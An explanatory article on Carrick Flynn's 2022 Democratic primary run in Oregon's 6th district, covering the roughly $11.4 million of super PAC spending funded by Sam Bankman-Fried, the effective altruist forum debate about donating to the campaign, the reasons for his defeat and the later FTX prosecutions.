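# Carrick Flynn's 2022 congressional campaign and whether effective altruists should run for office

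## What happened in Oregon's 6th district in 2022?

Carrick Flynn, an American researcher, ran for the US House of Representatives in Oregon's 6th congressional district in 2022 as a Democrat whose first priority was preventing pandemics. He came second of nine in the Democratic primary on 17 May, with half as many votes as the winner, state representative Andrea Salinas. The race drew attention far beyond Oregon because of Flynn's backers. He came out of the effective altruism movement, and a political committee funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and then the movement's best-known donor, spent about $11.4 million trying to get him nominated.

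Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of money or effort. Some effective altruists (EAs) give to global health charities, while others work on catastrophes that may be unlikely but would be enormous, especially pandemics and disasters caused by advanced artificial intelligence.

A primary is the election in which a party's voters choose their candidate for the general election in November. Sitting members of Congress seldom lose primaries, so newcomers look for open seats, where no sitting member is running. Oregon's 6th district was open in 2022 because the state had gained the seat after the 2020 census and nobody had ever held it. The legislature had drawn the district to lean Democratic.

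Money enters American elections in two main ways. Hard money goes directly to a candidate's campaign, which decides how to spend it. In 2022, the law limited each donor to giving a candidate $2,900 per election, or $5,800 for the primary and general election combined. The other way is through a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts for or against a candidate but may not give the candidate money or coordinate its spending with the campaign, so its ads are called independent expenditures. One rich donor can therefore spend millions supporting a candidate without ever speaking to them, and the candidate has no say in the ads.

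### The candidate

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, a small town in Oregon's Coast Range, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's house. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship and then got into Yale Law School. According to Willamette Week (2022), a Portland newspaper, he never practised law, although he was admitted to the New York bar. He spent five years abroad doing legal and human rights work, then worked on AI strategy and policy at Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. He later took a research post at Georgetown University. When the pandemic hit in 2020, he moved back to Oregon and settled in McMinnville, inside what would become the new district.

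Flynn had a background in AI but ran on pandemics, partly because he had worked on them too. In *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, a profile for Oregon Public Broadcasting, Dirk VanderHart (2022) reported that Flynn began studying pandemics in 2015 and helped write a policy that ended up in a White House proposal on preparedness. Congress dropped the plan from the infrastructure bill it passed in 2021. Flynn called that "insanity" and gave it as a key reason for running. Pandemics were also a more timely subject than AI, since every voter in the district had just lived through COVID-19 and ChatGPT was still months from release.

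Even so, most voters heard about issues other than pandemics. Flynn's website listed pandemics below tech jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship. He also criticised Oregon's land use rules and talked about what protections for the spotted owl had done to his home town's economy. The ads funded by outside money presented him as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs.

### The race

Protect Our Future, the super PAC that would dominate the contest, registered on 18 January 2022, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*. Its stated purpose was to elect champions of pandemic prevention. It was legally a hybrid PAC, with a second account for donating directly to candidates, but it had made no such donations as of July. By the end of June it had raised $28 million, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, an executive at his exchange FTX, according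 to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). Bankman-Fried's fortune was estimated at $21 billion in the spring of 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

Flynn launched his campaign in February. Donations came in quickly, helped by online appeals to EAs, and by late April he had reported $830,000, more than nearly every rival. Most of it came from outside Oregon. His campaign's final total was $1,147,786, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*.

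The outside money first arrived on 22 February. In *A Super PAC Continues to Spend Big on the New Congressional Seat*, Rachel Monahan put the first round at $1.37 million and thought half a million dollars of television was notable about thirteen weeks before the vote. She calculated that television spending alone would pass $3.5 million by primary day if the pace held, and it eventually reached $5.8 million. Protect Our Future PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2022) listed $3.6 million in total spending of all kinds by 24 March. That month Matt West, an Intel engineer in the race, filed a complaint alleging that the super PAC had obtained special access to the campaign's stock footage, which would have broken the ban on coordination. The campaign denied the allegation.

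Flynn told reporters he had been as surprised as anyone. "The outside money, I didn't actually realize how that worked until I was running," he said in The Hill's *Mystery candidate shakes up Oregon House contest*. He also said he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried, though they had indirect connections. Flynn's wife and Bankman-Fried had both worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 and 2018, she in Britain and he in the United States. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that endorsed Flynn, and the president of Protect Our Future had been a strategist there.

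Salinas was the candidate of the state's Democratic establishment, with endorsements from the governor, a congresswoman from a neighbouring district, the service employees' union and Planned Parenthood's political arm. She had raised less than $600,000 by early April. The other candidates included fellow state representative Teresa Alonso Leon, former county commissioner Loretta Smith, physician Kathleen Harder and cryptocurrency investor Cody Reynolds, who was putting $2.5 million of his own money into the race.

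Two more groups backed Flynn in April. On 5 April, Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC that described its mission as supporting Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, spent almost $847,000 on door-to-door canvassing for Flynn, who is white. On 11 April, news broke that House Majority PAC was buying about $1 million of advertising for him. House Majority PAC has close ties to the Democratic leadership in the House, then under Nancy Pelosi, and normally spends against Republicans. VanderHart (2022) reported that day in *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite* that six of the nine Democrats in the primary had denounced the move. Jeff Merkley, one of Oregon's two senators, called it "flat-out wrong".

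House Majority PAC never explained its support for Flynn beyond saying that it was a step towards holding the House. Rivals suspected a trade, and their suspicion came to look reasonable after the primary, when they learned that Bankman-Fried had given the group $6 million on 4 April, a week before its support became public. The gift made up most of the $9.8 million the group raised that month, according to *Nancy Pelosi’s House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire* (Monahan, 2022), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. No public evidence of an explicit bargain has emerged, but the group rarely enters primaries, and Flynn was an unknown.

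The source of the canvassing money also stayed hidden until after the vote. Justice Unites Us began spending only in April, so it did not have to name its donors until 20 May, three days after the primary. Justice Unites Us PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022) listed Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy group in Washington, as the sole donor. Reporters phoned Protect Our Care, which knew nothing about the donation. On 24 May the PAC amended the filing to name Protect Our Future and called the first entry a "typo", according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed*. The donation was $896,581.14, exactly $50,000 more than the canvassing bill of $846,581.14, which suggests that the donor based the amount on the bill.

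Meanwhile the advertising sped up. Protect Our Future PAC reported a total of $7.0 million on 22 April. At about that point, no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside spending as Flynn. By 4 May the PAC's total was $10.2 million, after a single television purchase of $1.3 million the day before. A poll taken for Salinas's campaign on 2 and 3 May had her at 18% and Flynn at 14%, with everyone else below 10% and at least 23% undecided. On 11 May, six days before the vote, the super PAC began running attack ads against Salinas on television, on radio, online and by mail. She was the only Democrat it spent money against that year.

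### Adding up the money

Accounts of the race put its cost at $10 million, $11.4 million or $13 million. The figures differ because they include different things, and each has a sound basis.

The best record is ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, a dated list of every payment. It lists $10,452,690 for Flynn and $935,705 against Salinas, a total of $11.4 million. Of the money for Flynn, $5.8 million went to television, $2.7 million to online ads, about $870,000 to mail and about $460,000 to radio. The rest paid for production, phone calls, yard signs and similar expenses. The PAC spent roughly half of the money for Flynn on or after 19 April, in the last four weeks of the campaign.

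The $11.4 million excludes the $847,000 spent on canvassing. Protect Our Future gave that money to another committee, so it was not among the super PAC's own independent expenditures, and ProPublica's list has no canvassing entry. Some early reports included it. Nigel Jaquiss, in *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million*, put Protect Our Future's spending at $5.8 million by 6 April, including the door-knockers. The super PAC's own payments came to about $4.9 million by then, and the canvassing accounts for nearly all the difference.

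House Majority PAC's spending was also separate. ProPublica's *House Majority Pac Independent Expenditures* lists six payments supporting Flynn between 12 and 19 April, which total $939,477.

| Outside spending on Flynn's side | Amount | Part of the $11.4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, for Flynn | $10,452,690 | Yes |
| Protect Our Future, against Salinas | $935,705 | Yes |
| Justice Unites Us, canvassing for Flynn | $846,581 | No |
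| House Majority PAC, ads for Flynn | $939,477 | No |
| All three groups | $13,174,453 | |

The bottom line is one source of the "$13 million" figure. Another is Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022), which reported shortly before the vote that Bankman-Fried had given Protect Our Future $13 million. That money was for all the group's races across the country, not just Flynn's. The full cost of the effort to nominate Flynn was about $14.3 million, including the three groups' spending and the $1.15 million of hard money.

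### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 37.0% |
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.5% |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.3% |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% |
| Kathleen Harder | 5,510 | 7.8% |
| Teresa Alonso Leon | 4,626 | 6.6% |
| Two others | 509 | 0.7% |
| Total | 70,471 | |

Protect Our Future spent $11.4 million, or about $870 for each of the 13,052 votes Flynn received. Including the money from all three groups, the figure is about $1,010. People often quoted numbers like these afterwards. They are a fair measure of how expensive the campaign was, but a very poor guide to what one more vote would have cost.

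The average cost per vote counts every Flynn voter, including those who would have chosen him anyway, and treats the first ad a household saw as equal to the fortieth. Suppose, for illustration, that Flynn would have won 3,000 votes with no outside help, that the first $6 million brought him 9,000 more, and that the remaining $5.4 million brought the last thousand or so. The average is still $870, but each of those last votes cost more than $5,000. If the late advertising put people off, the extra money reduced his vote. The average is an even worse measure of the attack ads, which were meant to lower Salinas's vote, because a Salinas supporter who switched to Smith would have helped Flynn without adding to his count. To win, Flynn needed either 13,050 additional votes or 6,525 people to switch from Salinas to him, and the spending records can't show what either would have cost.

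Flynn congratulated Salinas and offered her his full support. He later gave her campaign $2,900, the legal maximum for the general election, and said publicly that he had earned less than $45,000 the year before. Carol Greenough, a local Democratic organiser who had harshly criticised his candidacy, cited the donation when she asked readers of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to back Salinas too. Most forecasters rated the seat a toss-up or only leaning Democratic. On 1 November, House Majority PAC booked about $950,000 of television advertising against the Republican, Mike Erickson, which was more than its total spending on Flynn. Salinas won by 7,210 votes, 50.0% to 47.5%. She was re-elected with 53.3% in 2024 and 58.4% in November 2026.

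## Was backing Flynn a good bet, and what did it cost?

Flynn's supporters made their case publicly before most of the money arrived, so their reasoning can be checked. Andrew Snyder-Beattie made the main argument in early February 2022 in an EA Forum post, *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* (2022), where he asked readers to give the legal maximum. Snyder-Beattie, who posted as ASB, was a close friend of Flynn's and led grantmaking on pandemics at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to EA, but he was writing in a personal capacity.

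### The case for giving

Snyder-Beattie first estimated the value of winning the seat. He supposed that Flynn, once elected, would add a 1-in-500 chance of eventually passing something as important as the Biden administration's $65 billion pandemic plan, which Congress had left almost entirely unfunded. Multiplying $65 billion by that probability gives an expected value of $130 million in spending.

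That result depends on the 1-in-500 figure, for which he gave no derivation. He presented it as modest for a junior member whose influence would mostly come years later. At 1 in 5,000, the result falls to $13 million.

Candidates for Congress spend much of their time phoning people to ask for money. He then estimated that if donors met the campaign's $1 million target at once, Flynn would get back at least 250 hours, which would raise his chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points. At $1 million for 2 points, donating to the campaign is better than donating elsewhere if having Flynn in Congress would do more good than $50 million of other donations.

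This estimate depends mainly on how many hours it takes to gain a point. The number of hours is plausible, at about 17 a week until the primary, but nobody had evidence that a newcomer gains a point for every 125 hours he spends on something other than fundraising. The estimate also left out whatever the $1 million would buy, because Snyder-Beattie assumed the campaign would raise the money anyway, only later and with more effort.

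The two published calculations don't establish that the seat was worth more than the $50 million threshold. He granted that $130 million of government spending is worth less than $130 million of well-aimed donations, by a factor of ten at most. That puts the pandemic plan's value between $13 million and $130 million, a range that includes the threshold. He thought the threshold was easy to clear because Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before, 100,000 times as much, but one new member out of 435 controls very little of that spending. The seat may well have been worth more than $50 million anyway, since some supporters also valued having a member who understood the risks from AI, which neither calculation counted.

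Zach Stein-Perlman, a self-described elections junkie who had wanted Flynn to win, gave a much less favourable estimate after the defeat. In *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, Stein-Perlman (2022) complained that donors had hardly discussed the value of an additional dollar. Asked for his own figure, he guessed that it bought a 1-in-500-million chance of changing the result. That is 0.2 percentage points per million dollars, a tenth of Snyder-Beattie's figure, and it raises the break-even value of the seat to $500 million. A $2,900 donation had about a 1-in-17,000 chance of deciding the election on Snyder-Beattie's numbers and a 1-in-170,000 chance on Stein-Perlman's.

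Timing may explain much of the gap. Snyder-Beattie was writing before the super PAC had spent anything. Stein-Perlman was describing a long-shot candidate in a race that was already heavily funded, and said a dollar would do more in a cheaper or closer one. Both could be roughly right, in which case giving was a reasonable gamble in February but a poor one in May. Stein-Perlman called donating to Flynn "totally reasonable" but objected to how people had decided to do it.

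### The price of a seat

Nathan Young, another Forum user, wrote that the whole outside effort was a bet "we'd take again". He assumed that $13 million had raised Flynn's chance of winning the primary from 5% to 30%, and that a Democratic nominee would have an 80% chance of winning in November. He put the cost at about $60 million per seat, but his assumptions give $65 million ($13 million divided by 0.25, then by 0.8).

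His $13 million is the figure for all national super PACs in Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). It leaves out hard money, but that matters little compared with the uncertainty about the 25 points.

One critic replied that Young had treated the choice as $13 million or nothing, when perhaps $3 million would have brought Flynn to between 25% and 28%, and $10 million to 29.9%. Young took this to mean that $60 million was too high an estimate for the cost of a seat, since donors could win one for less by spreading the same money over more races. That applies to future campaigns that spend less, but if the critic's figures are right, most of the money spent on Flynn's campaign did very little to help him.

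The other objection was to the 30%, which Young took from the forecasting site Metaculus. The critic suspected that many of the forecasters were also fans of Flynn. Young called this an "exceptionally cheap attack" on the best forecast available. He had a point, since anyone can say this about any forecast that turns out badly. But small changes in the forecast change the price a lot, as the table shows. Every row keeps Young's other estimates, 5% without the money and 80% for November.

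| Assumption | Points added in the primary | Cost per seat |
|---|---|---|
| Young's own: $13 million takes Flynn to 30% | 25 | $65 million |
| The first $3 million, on the critic's figures | 20 to 23 | $16 million to $19 million |
| The other $10 million, on the critic's figures | 2 to 5 | $250 million to $625 million |
| $13 million takes Flynn only to 10% | 5 | $325 million |
| $13 million takes Flynn to 47% | 42 | $39 million |

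The critic's figures, like Young's, were illustrations, and nobody knows the true relationship between ad spending and votes. But the returns to advertising must shrink at some point, and Protect Our Future spent much of its money late, when voters had already seen a great many ads. The early spending could have been a bargain while the late spending was nearly wasted.

Young also thought the spending had value as a signal, because a politician in a tight race who saw a donor spend $13 million on an unknown candidate might take up pandemic prevention in the hope of similar help. Another user wondered how valuable it would be to elect people who adopted the cause for that reason.

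### Even odds and close races

Forecasts of Flynn's chances differed widely from the start. On 3 February, Stein-Perlman put them at about 5%, because Flynn had no name recognition, government experience or major endorsements. Other users replying to Snyder-Beattie that month estimated 20% to 50%, pointing to Flynn's fundraising, life story and strong campaign team. The final community forecast on Metaculus' *Will Carrick Flynn win the Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district?* was 47%, from 104 forecasters, well above the 30% that Young quoted. Late in the race, the betting market PredictIt had Flynn and Salinas at about 50% each.

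Some supporters took the even odds to mean that the race was close and that a little more help could decide it. *Why helping the Flynn campaign is especially useful right now* (2022), an appeal posted eight days before the deadline, called the race "quite tight" based on the poll that had Flynn four points behind Salinas. Daniel Eth, a Flynn donor, objected to this kind of inference in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022). He wrote that with so many voters undecided, the odds more likely meant that the race was very uncertain.

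The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to help, because a candidate wins whenever the final margin is above zero, but an extra vote changes the result only if the margin is almost exactly zero. Suppose the expected margin is a tie, so each candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and the likely error follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 100 extra votes in an electorate of 70,000 raise the chance of winning by about 2.8 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the same 100 votes raise it by about 0.4 points, so a volunteer has about one-seventh as much effect.

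The Oregon race was much more like the second case. Flynn lost by 18.5 percentage points, which would be unsurprising if the standard deviation were 15 points but practically impossible if it were 2.

### What one defeat can show

A bet with a one-in-five chance of winning loses four times out of five, so Flynn's defeat alone is weak evidence about whether backing him was a good bet. Someone might have thought, on the morning of the primary, that his real chance of winning was equally likely to be 47% or 5%. Defeat was 53% likely if the first figure was right and 95% likely if the second was. After the result, this person should modestly raise their probability that the lower figure was right, from 50% to about 64%.

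The size of the defeat is stronger evidence. In February, Ryan Carey had given Flynn a better than 20% chance of winning. After the election, he thought the real figure had been nearer 10%, because Flynn "lost by a lot". But undecided voters can all move to the same candidate, so even a lopsided result may have been hard to foresee. The sceptics also made inaccurate forecasts. Before the super PAC arrived, Stein-Perlman's middle guess for Flynn's share of the vote was 10%, and Flynn got 18.5%.

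Eth defended the spending on different grounds, arguing that the lessons might be worth more than the campaign had cost. This is a value-of-information argument, which counts what an attempt teaches as a benefit whether or not it succeeds. He concluded that EAs could compete for open seats, that local office and recent ties to a district mattered a great deal, and that anyone who might run some day should vote in every election.

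A critic replied to him that the lessons were obvious. The critic said he had found most of them in ten minutes of searching for tips on running for Congress, and that half an hour with a Democratic strategist would probably have supplied the rest. Aaron Gertler, a former Forum moderator who had donated to Flynn, answered that the campaign's staff must have learned things they couldn't have found by searching, such as how many volunteers would turn up and how much money they could raise.

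Both are right about different information, but the critic has the stronger case on the price. Information is worth paying for only if it changes later decisions and couldn't have been obtained for less money. The campaign did change at least one donor's decisions. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, jefftk (2026) wrote that his biggest lesson from Flynn was to check early whether a candidate resonates with voters, and that having won local office is a good proxy for this. He applied that test four years later when he gave to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. But Stein-Perlman had listed Flynn's lack of government experience as a reason for doubt on the day people began discussing the donation, so the campaign made a known lesson vivid to people who had discounted it.

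The information Gertler had in mind came mostly from running the campaign itself, which cost about $1.1 million. That information was plausibly worth the price to a movement that meant to try again. The other $13 million bought one more finding, that enormous outside spending doesn't guarantee a win, and Stein-Perlman responded that some people already knew that.

### Who spoke up

Stein-Perlman estimated that individual EAs gave about $900,000 to the campaign, which would be most of its hard money. EAs pride themselves on checking whether donations work, but they did little checking in this case, and people disagreed about why.

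The argument began in the comments on the first appeal. Carey asked readers to think twice before posting about the race, because local media could pick up anything they wrote. This request, combined with Snyder-Beattie's glowing endorsement, worried Oliver Habryka, another Forum user. It seemed obvious to him that community leaders would punish anyone who criticised Flynn, and he expected negative evidence to be "systematically filtered out". Carey replied that he was asking for political sensitivity and did not want to silence disagreement, and Habryka accepted that he had read too much into the comment. Habryka had also doubted a claim that Flynn's work in India might have saved thousands of lives. He and Snyder-Beattie went through the background documents together and agreed that the documents supported the claim well enough.

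After the primary, a donor who had given the maximum and made calls for the campaign told readers of Eth's post that Habryka had been right. He had noticed the hostile press, the shortage of local donors and volunteers, and a poll in which 26% of voters viewed Flynn unfavourably, compared with 7% for Salinas. He had kept quiet for fear of hurting Flynn's chances, but later thought this fear made little sense because journalists already knew about the bad coverage. He had also assumed that others had a good reason for their silence and that the forecasts already reflected the bad news.

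Gertler doubted that fear explained much. He thought that publishing a case against donating took time, good arguments and a motive as well as courage, and that anyone could use a pseudonym. He suspected that nobody had had the time, arguments and motive. He moved moderately towards Habryka's view when one person told him that fear of angering others was partly why they hadn't commented.

The record supports a narrower complaint than Habryka's. Doubts about Flynn's chances appeared within hours of the appeal, and Stein-Perlman's sceptical comment got plenty of upvotes. But nobody posted a careful estimate of what further donations would do and revised it as the super PAC's millions came in. Gertler told readers he recommended the donation "highly". He later regretted the wording, and said there was some chance he wouldn't have given at all had he known how much a super PAC would spend. Anyone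 still deciding whether to give in April did know about that spending. By July, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* (2022) was arguing that the Forum's case for Flynn had been wrong from the beginning and that EAs would do better to influence officials already in office.

People also complained about the campaign's methods. The critic who found the lessons obvious said he had received campaign emails without signing up for them, and suspected that an EA organisation had shared his address or someone had taken it from an EA website. He added that the campaign had urged a fellow organiser of his local group to fly to Oregon and knock on doors. A volunteer replied that friends had probably sent that appeal, and that the campaign denied paying or offering to pay for anyone's flight.

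### The FTX cases

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after Salinas won the general election. A month later, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an eight-count indictment of Bankman-Fried that included a charge of conspiring to break campaign finance law.

In a revised indictment in February 2023, prosecutors alleged that he and his colleagues had made more than 300 illegal political contributions worth tens of millions of dollars, using either corporate money or straw donors, who gave someone else's money under their own names. Nishad Singh, the executive who had given $1 million to Protect Our Future, pleaded guilty that month to six counts, including conspiracy to make unlawful political contributions. Ryan Salame, an executive who had given mainly to Republicans, admitted to a similar conspiracy in September 2023. A judge later sentenced him to seven and a half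 years in prison for that and for running an unlicensed money transmitting business.

Bankman-Fried never stood trial on the campaign finance charge. Prosecutors dropped it in July 2023 because the Bahamas, which had extradited him, had not agreed to extradite him on that charge. In August they made the donations part of the fraud case, alleging that he had used stolen customer money to make more than $100 million in political contributions before the 2022 elections. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on all seven remaining counts of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March.

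The charges did not allege any wrongdoing by Flynn or his campaign. Bankman-Fried gave most of Protect Our Future's money under his own name, so that money doesn't fit the straw-donor allegation. Singh's $1 million is a closer fit, but the example prosecutors described in the indictment was a different gift, of at least $1 million to a super PAC associated with LGBTQ causes. If the allegation about customer money is right, FTX's customers probably paid for some of the advertising in Oregon without knowing it.

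No estimate from the spring of 2022 included that possibility, and small donors could hardly have foreseen it. Gertler gave before Protect Our Future entered the race, and said he had never considered that a rich backer might step in. FTX would have collapsed whether or not Flynn had run, so the campaign didn't cause most of the damage to EA's reputation. But in May Eth had counted it as good news that the bad press about Flynn and Bankman-Fried hadn't hurt the movement's reputation, and by the end of the year the bad press about Bankman-Fried had.

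## Why did Flynn lose, and did the outside money hurt him?

Daniel Eth published his post-mortem while officials were still counting votes, and he thought Flynn could have won. He mostly blamed problems a future candidate could fix by preparing years ahead, such as having no local allies and little practice talking like a politician. Others blamed the outside money backing Flynn, or the group that spent heavily to help Andrea Salinas.

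### The candidate

Eth thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first. Time in office shows voters what a politician does with power, and it makes endorsements easier to get because other politicians already know the candidate. Eth thought a record mattered even more for someone with super PAC money, since voters who distrust the donor need another reason to trust the candidate.

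Flynn had little record of any kind. Willamette Week reported that he had voted in only 2 of the 30 elections open to him since 2008 and had missed the 2020 presidential election. His campaign explained that he had spent many years abroad. Jeanne Atkins, a Democrat and former Oregon secretary of state, was unimpressed because Oregon routinely mails ballots to its voters living abroad.

He also offended people whose votes he needed. On a podcast in April, Flynn said part of him still resented city people for wrecking timber towns' livelihoods to protect the northern spotted owl. "It's an owl, looks like other owls," he said. He also expressed emotional sympathy for Timber Unity, a group that had protested against climate legislation, according to Willamette Week's *Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Says He Has an Emotional Affinity* (2022). Five environmental groups condemned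 him. His spokespeople said he had misspoken, but Flynn then defended the remarks, according to Willamette Week's *Environmental Groups Condemn Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn’s Comments on Spotted Owls* (2022).

Eth noticed that none of the other candidates seemed to have grown up in Oregon, yet critics treated Flynn, who had, as the outsider. He concluded that recent ties matter much more than old ones. _pk, a Forum commenter who lived just outside the district, agreed but thought these lessons were about more than appearances, because someone who has lived in a place for years and sat through committee meetings there is better prepared to represent it. *Why Friends and Neighbors?* (2019), by Rosie Campbell and colleagues, describes two British survey experiments that fit that view. Local roots mattered less to respondents who also had direct information about a politician's work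 for the area, so voters seem to use roots partly as a clue to behaviour.

Carol Greenough, the local Democratic organiser, thought the main problem was that voters never learned who Flynn was. Television often showed three ads for him in an hour, but people still asked her what his website meant by its claim that he had directed a billion dollars to health programmes. Local politicians were puzzled too. The Hill reported that Casey Kulla, a county commissioner, greeted him on a tour with "You are a real person!" Greenough wasn't a neutral observer, but her counts from federal filings showed fewer than 10 contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, against more than 750 for Salinas.

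Salinas was a strong opponent, which makes it easy to overstate the effect of Flynn's mistakes. Stapilus (2022), in *Other view*, a column on the primary results, credited her endorsements, her organisation and a message that appealed to the Democratic base. He saw the same pattern in the neighbouring 5th district, where Jamie McLeod-Skinner was beating a seven-term Democratic congressman with help from core party groups. Salinas might still have beaten a newcomer who had voted in every election and had not made Flynn's comments about owls.

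### What the advertising did

Protect Our Future's ads made Flynn famous, but they also became the main story reporters told about him. Two weeks before the vote, OPB (2022) wrote that big spending, rather than the issues facing voters, had dominated discussion of the race. In *Six Residents of His District Give Their Impressions of Carrick Flynn* (Monahan, 2022), one resident said people might have voted for him if they had known he came from nothing, but might now refuse because of his funding.

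Flynn said the local media had misrepresented his values. But he had skipped Willamette Week's endorsement interview, and his staff agreed to a 25-minute phone call only after two weeks of almost daily requests, according to the newspaper's *Carrick Flynn Says He’s No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022). A Forum user who had grown up in the district thought Flynn came to be defined by the crypto money because he hadn't defined himself.

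The most useful evidence about the ads is a poll of 400 likely Democratic voters that rival candidate Matt West's campaign paid for on 21–25 March, when Protect Our Future had spent about $3.6 million. Flynn had 18%, Salinas, West and Cody Reynolds had 6% each, and 37% of voters were undecided, according to Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency-Backed Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Leads Race, Opposing Campaign Poll Found* (2022). The three groups backing Flynn then spent about $9.5 million more, and he finished with 18.5% of the vote to Salinas's 37%.

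The poll put Flynn at 18% of all respondents, which was 29% of those who had made up their minds, so his support weakened after the poll. West's campaign released the results to attract outside help, and the margin of error on Flynn's figure was about 4 points. Even if the poll was off by that much, there is no sign that the later money won over undecided voters. The poll also suggested that Salinas and West could both overtake Flynn once voters heard their life stories.

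Experiments on political advertising would predict an early lead that fades. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports the best-known one, in which Alan Gerber and colleagues had the Texas governor's campaign randomise when and how heavily its television ads ran in different parts of the state. The experiment used about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Support for the governor rose strongly where the ads were running, but the effect soon disappeared. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) examined 49 field experiments, mostly on contact such as canvassing and mail, and found an average persuasive effect of zero in general elections. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. So ads could plausibly have given Flynn his early lead, but it was harder to keep once voters heard about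 other candidates.

Whether the ads also drove people away is harder to tell. One Oregonian wrote on Twitter that getting Flynn flyers several times a week for months had made them certain not to vote for him, and Forum users found many similar complaints. But the people complaining may never have been likely to vote for Flynn. His high unfavourable rating in the polls is better evidence that he had put people off, but it doesn't show how much was due to the ads and how much to the owl controversy.

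In an experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013), people who learned who had paid for an attack ad became more supportive of the candidate it attacked. That supports the idea that voters discount a message when they know who paid for it. But most of Protect Our Future's ads praised Flynn, and the experiment didn't test ads that praise a candidate.

### Did the amount matter?

Eth concluded that the link to crypto had hurt Flynn more than he expected, but he doubted the size of the spending was the main problem. Bankman-Fried also backed more experienced candidates with $1 million or $2 million each, and several had won or were about to. Their opponents called them tools of crypto too, mostly without success. Eth thought voters would react to $10 million much as they would to $2 million, because people are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers.

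Another Forum user replied that $10 million can matter even if voters don't notice the difference. One donor provided nearly all of Flynn's support, which was unusual for a well-funded candidate. The race also became the most expensive primary in the country, which drew national reporters and may have rallied other groups behind a rival. On this view, donors could safely spend until the spending itself became news.

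The table lists everyone on whom Protect Our Future spent more than $900,000, using payments recorded by ProPublica.

| Candidate | Spending in support | Highest office already held | Outcome in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn, Oregon | $10.45 million | None | Lost primary |
| Lucy McBath, Georgia | $1.92 million | US representative | Won seat |
| Jasmine Crockett, Texas | $1.45 million | State representative | Won seat |
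| Adam Hollier, Michigan | $1.06 million | State senator | Lost primary |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | $1.04 million | State senator | Won seat |
| Shontel Brown, Ohio | $1.01 million | US representative | Won seat |
| Robert Garcia, California | $1.00 million | Mayor of Long Beach | Won seat |
| Morgan McGarvey, Kentucky | $0.97 million | State senator | Won seat |
| Maxwell Frost, Florida | $0.96 million | None | Won seat |

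The comparison can't show whether Flynn lost because of his inexperience or because of the amount of outside money. He was the only candidate in it who received more than $2 million, and all but one of the others had held office. The exception, Frost, was a 25-year-old organiser who won his primary three months after Eth wrote. His win shows that a newcomer could win with Bankman-Fried's money, which slightly supports the view that the amount was to blame. But Frost was running in Orlando, where he grew up, and Protect Our Future may have chosen candidates who were likely to win anyway.

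Forum users also cited a 2017 study by Adam Bonica, a political scientist, which found that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins contested primaries. One user estimated from Bonica's chart that a candidate with Flynn's share of the money, about 90%, should win about 85% of the time. But that figure counts only Flynn's and Salinas's money, and most of Flynn's was super PAC spending, whereas Bonica studied the money candidates raise themselves. Bonica argues that early money helps by keeping candidates from dropping out and by attracting support from professional political organisations. A few hundred thousand dollars might do both as effectively as $10 million.

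Bonica also warned that a candidate's chances of winning could affect fundraising, rather than the reverse, because donors give to candidates they expect to win. Money from many local donors is then partly a sign of popularity, and Flynn raised very little locally. By mid-April he had received 60% more in itemised donations than Salinas, but only 2.5% of his came from Oregon, compared with 80% of hers.

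### BOLD PAC and the question of luck

Salinas also had outside help. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, spent about $1.4 million on her, its largest independent expenditure for any candidate up to then. Matthew Yglesias, a political journalist, argued on the Forum that this was a coincidence of timing, because he believed Salinas was the only viable chance that year to add a Hispanic Democrat to the House. He thought that if Flynn had faced a non-Hispanic state legislator, Protect Our Future's money might have drawn no outside spending in response, and Flynn might have won.

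_pk replied that House Majority PAC made its first payment for Flynn on 12 April and BOLD PAC made its first for Salinas on 21 April. _pk read BOLD PAC's spending as a response to the party leadership's attempt to defeat a leading Latina candidate.

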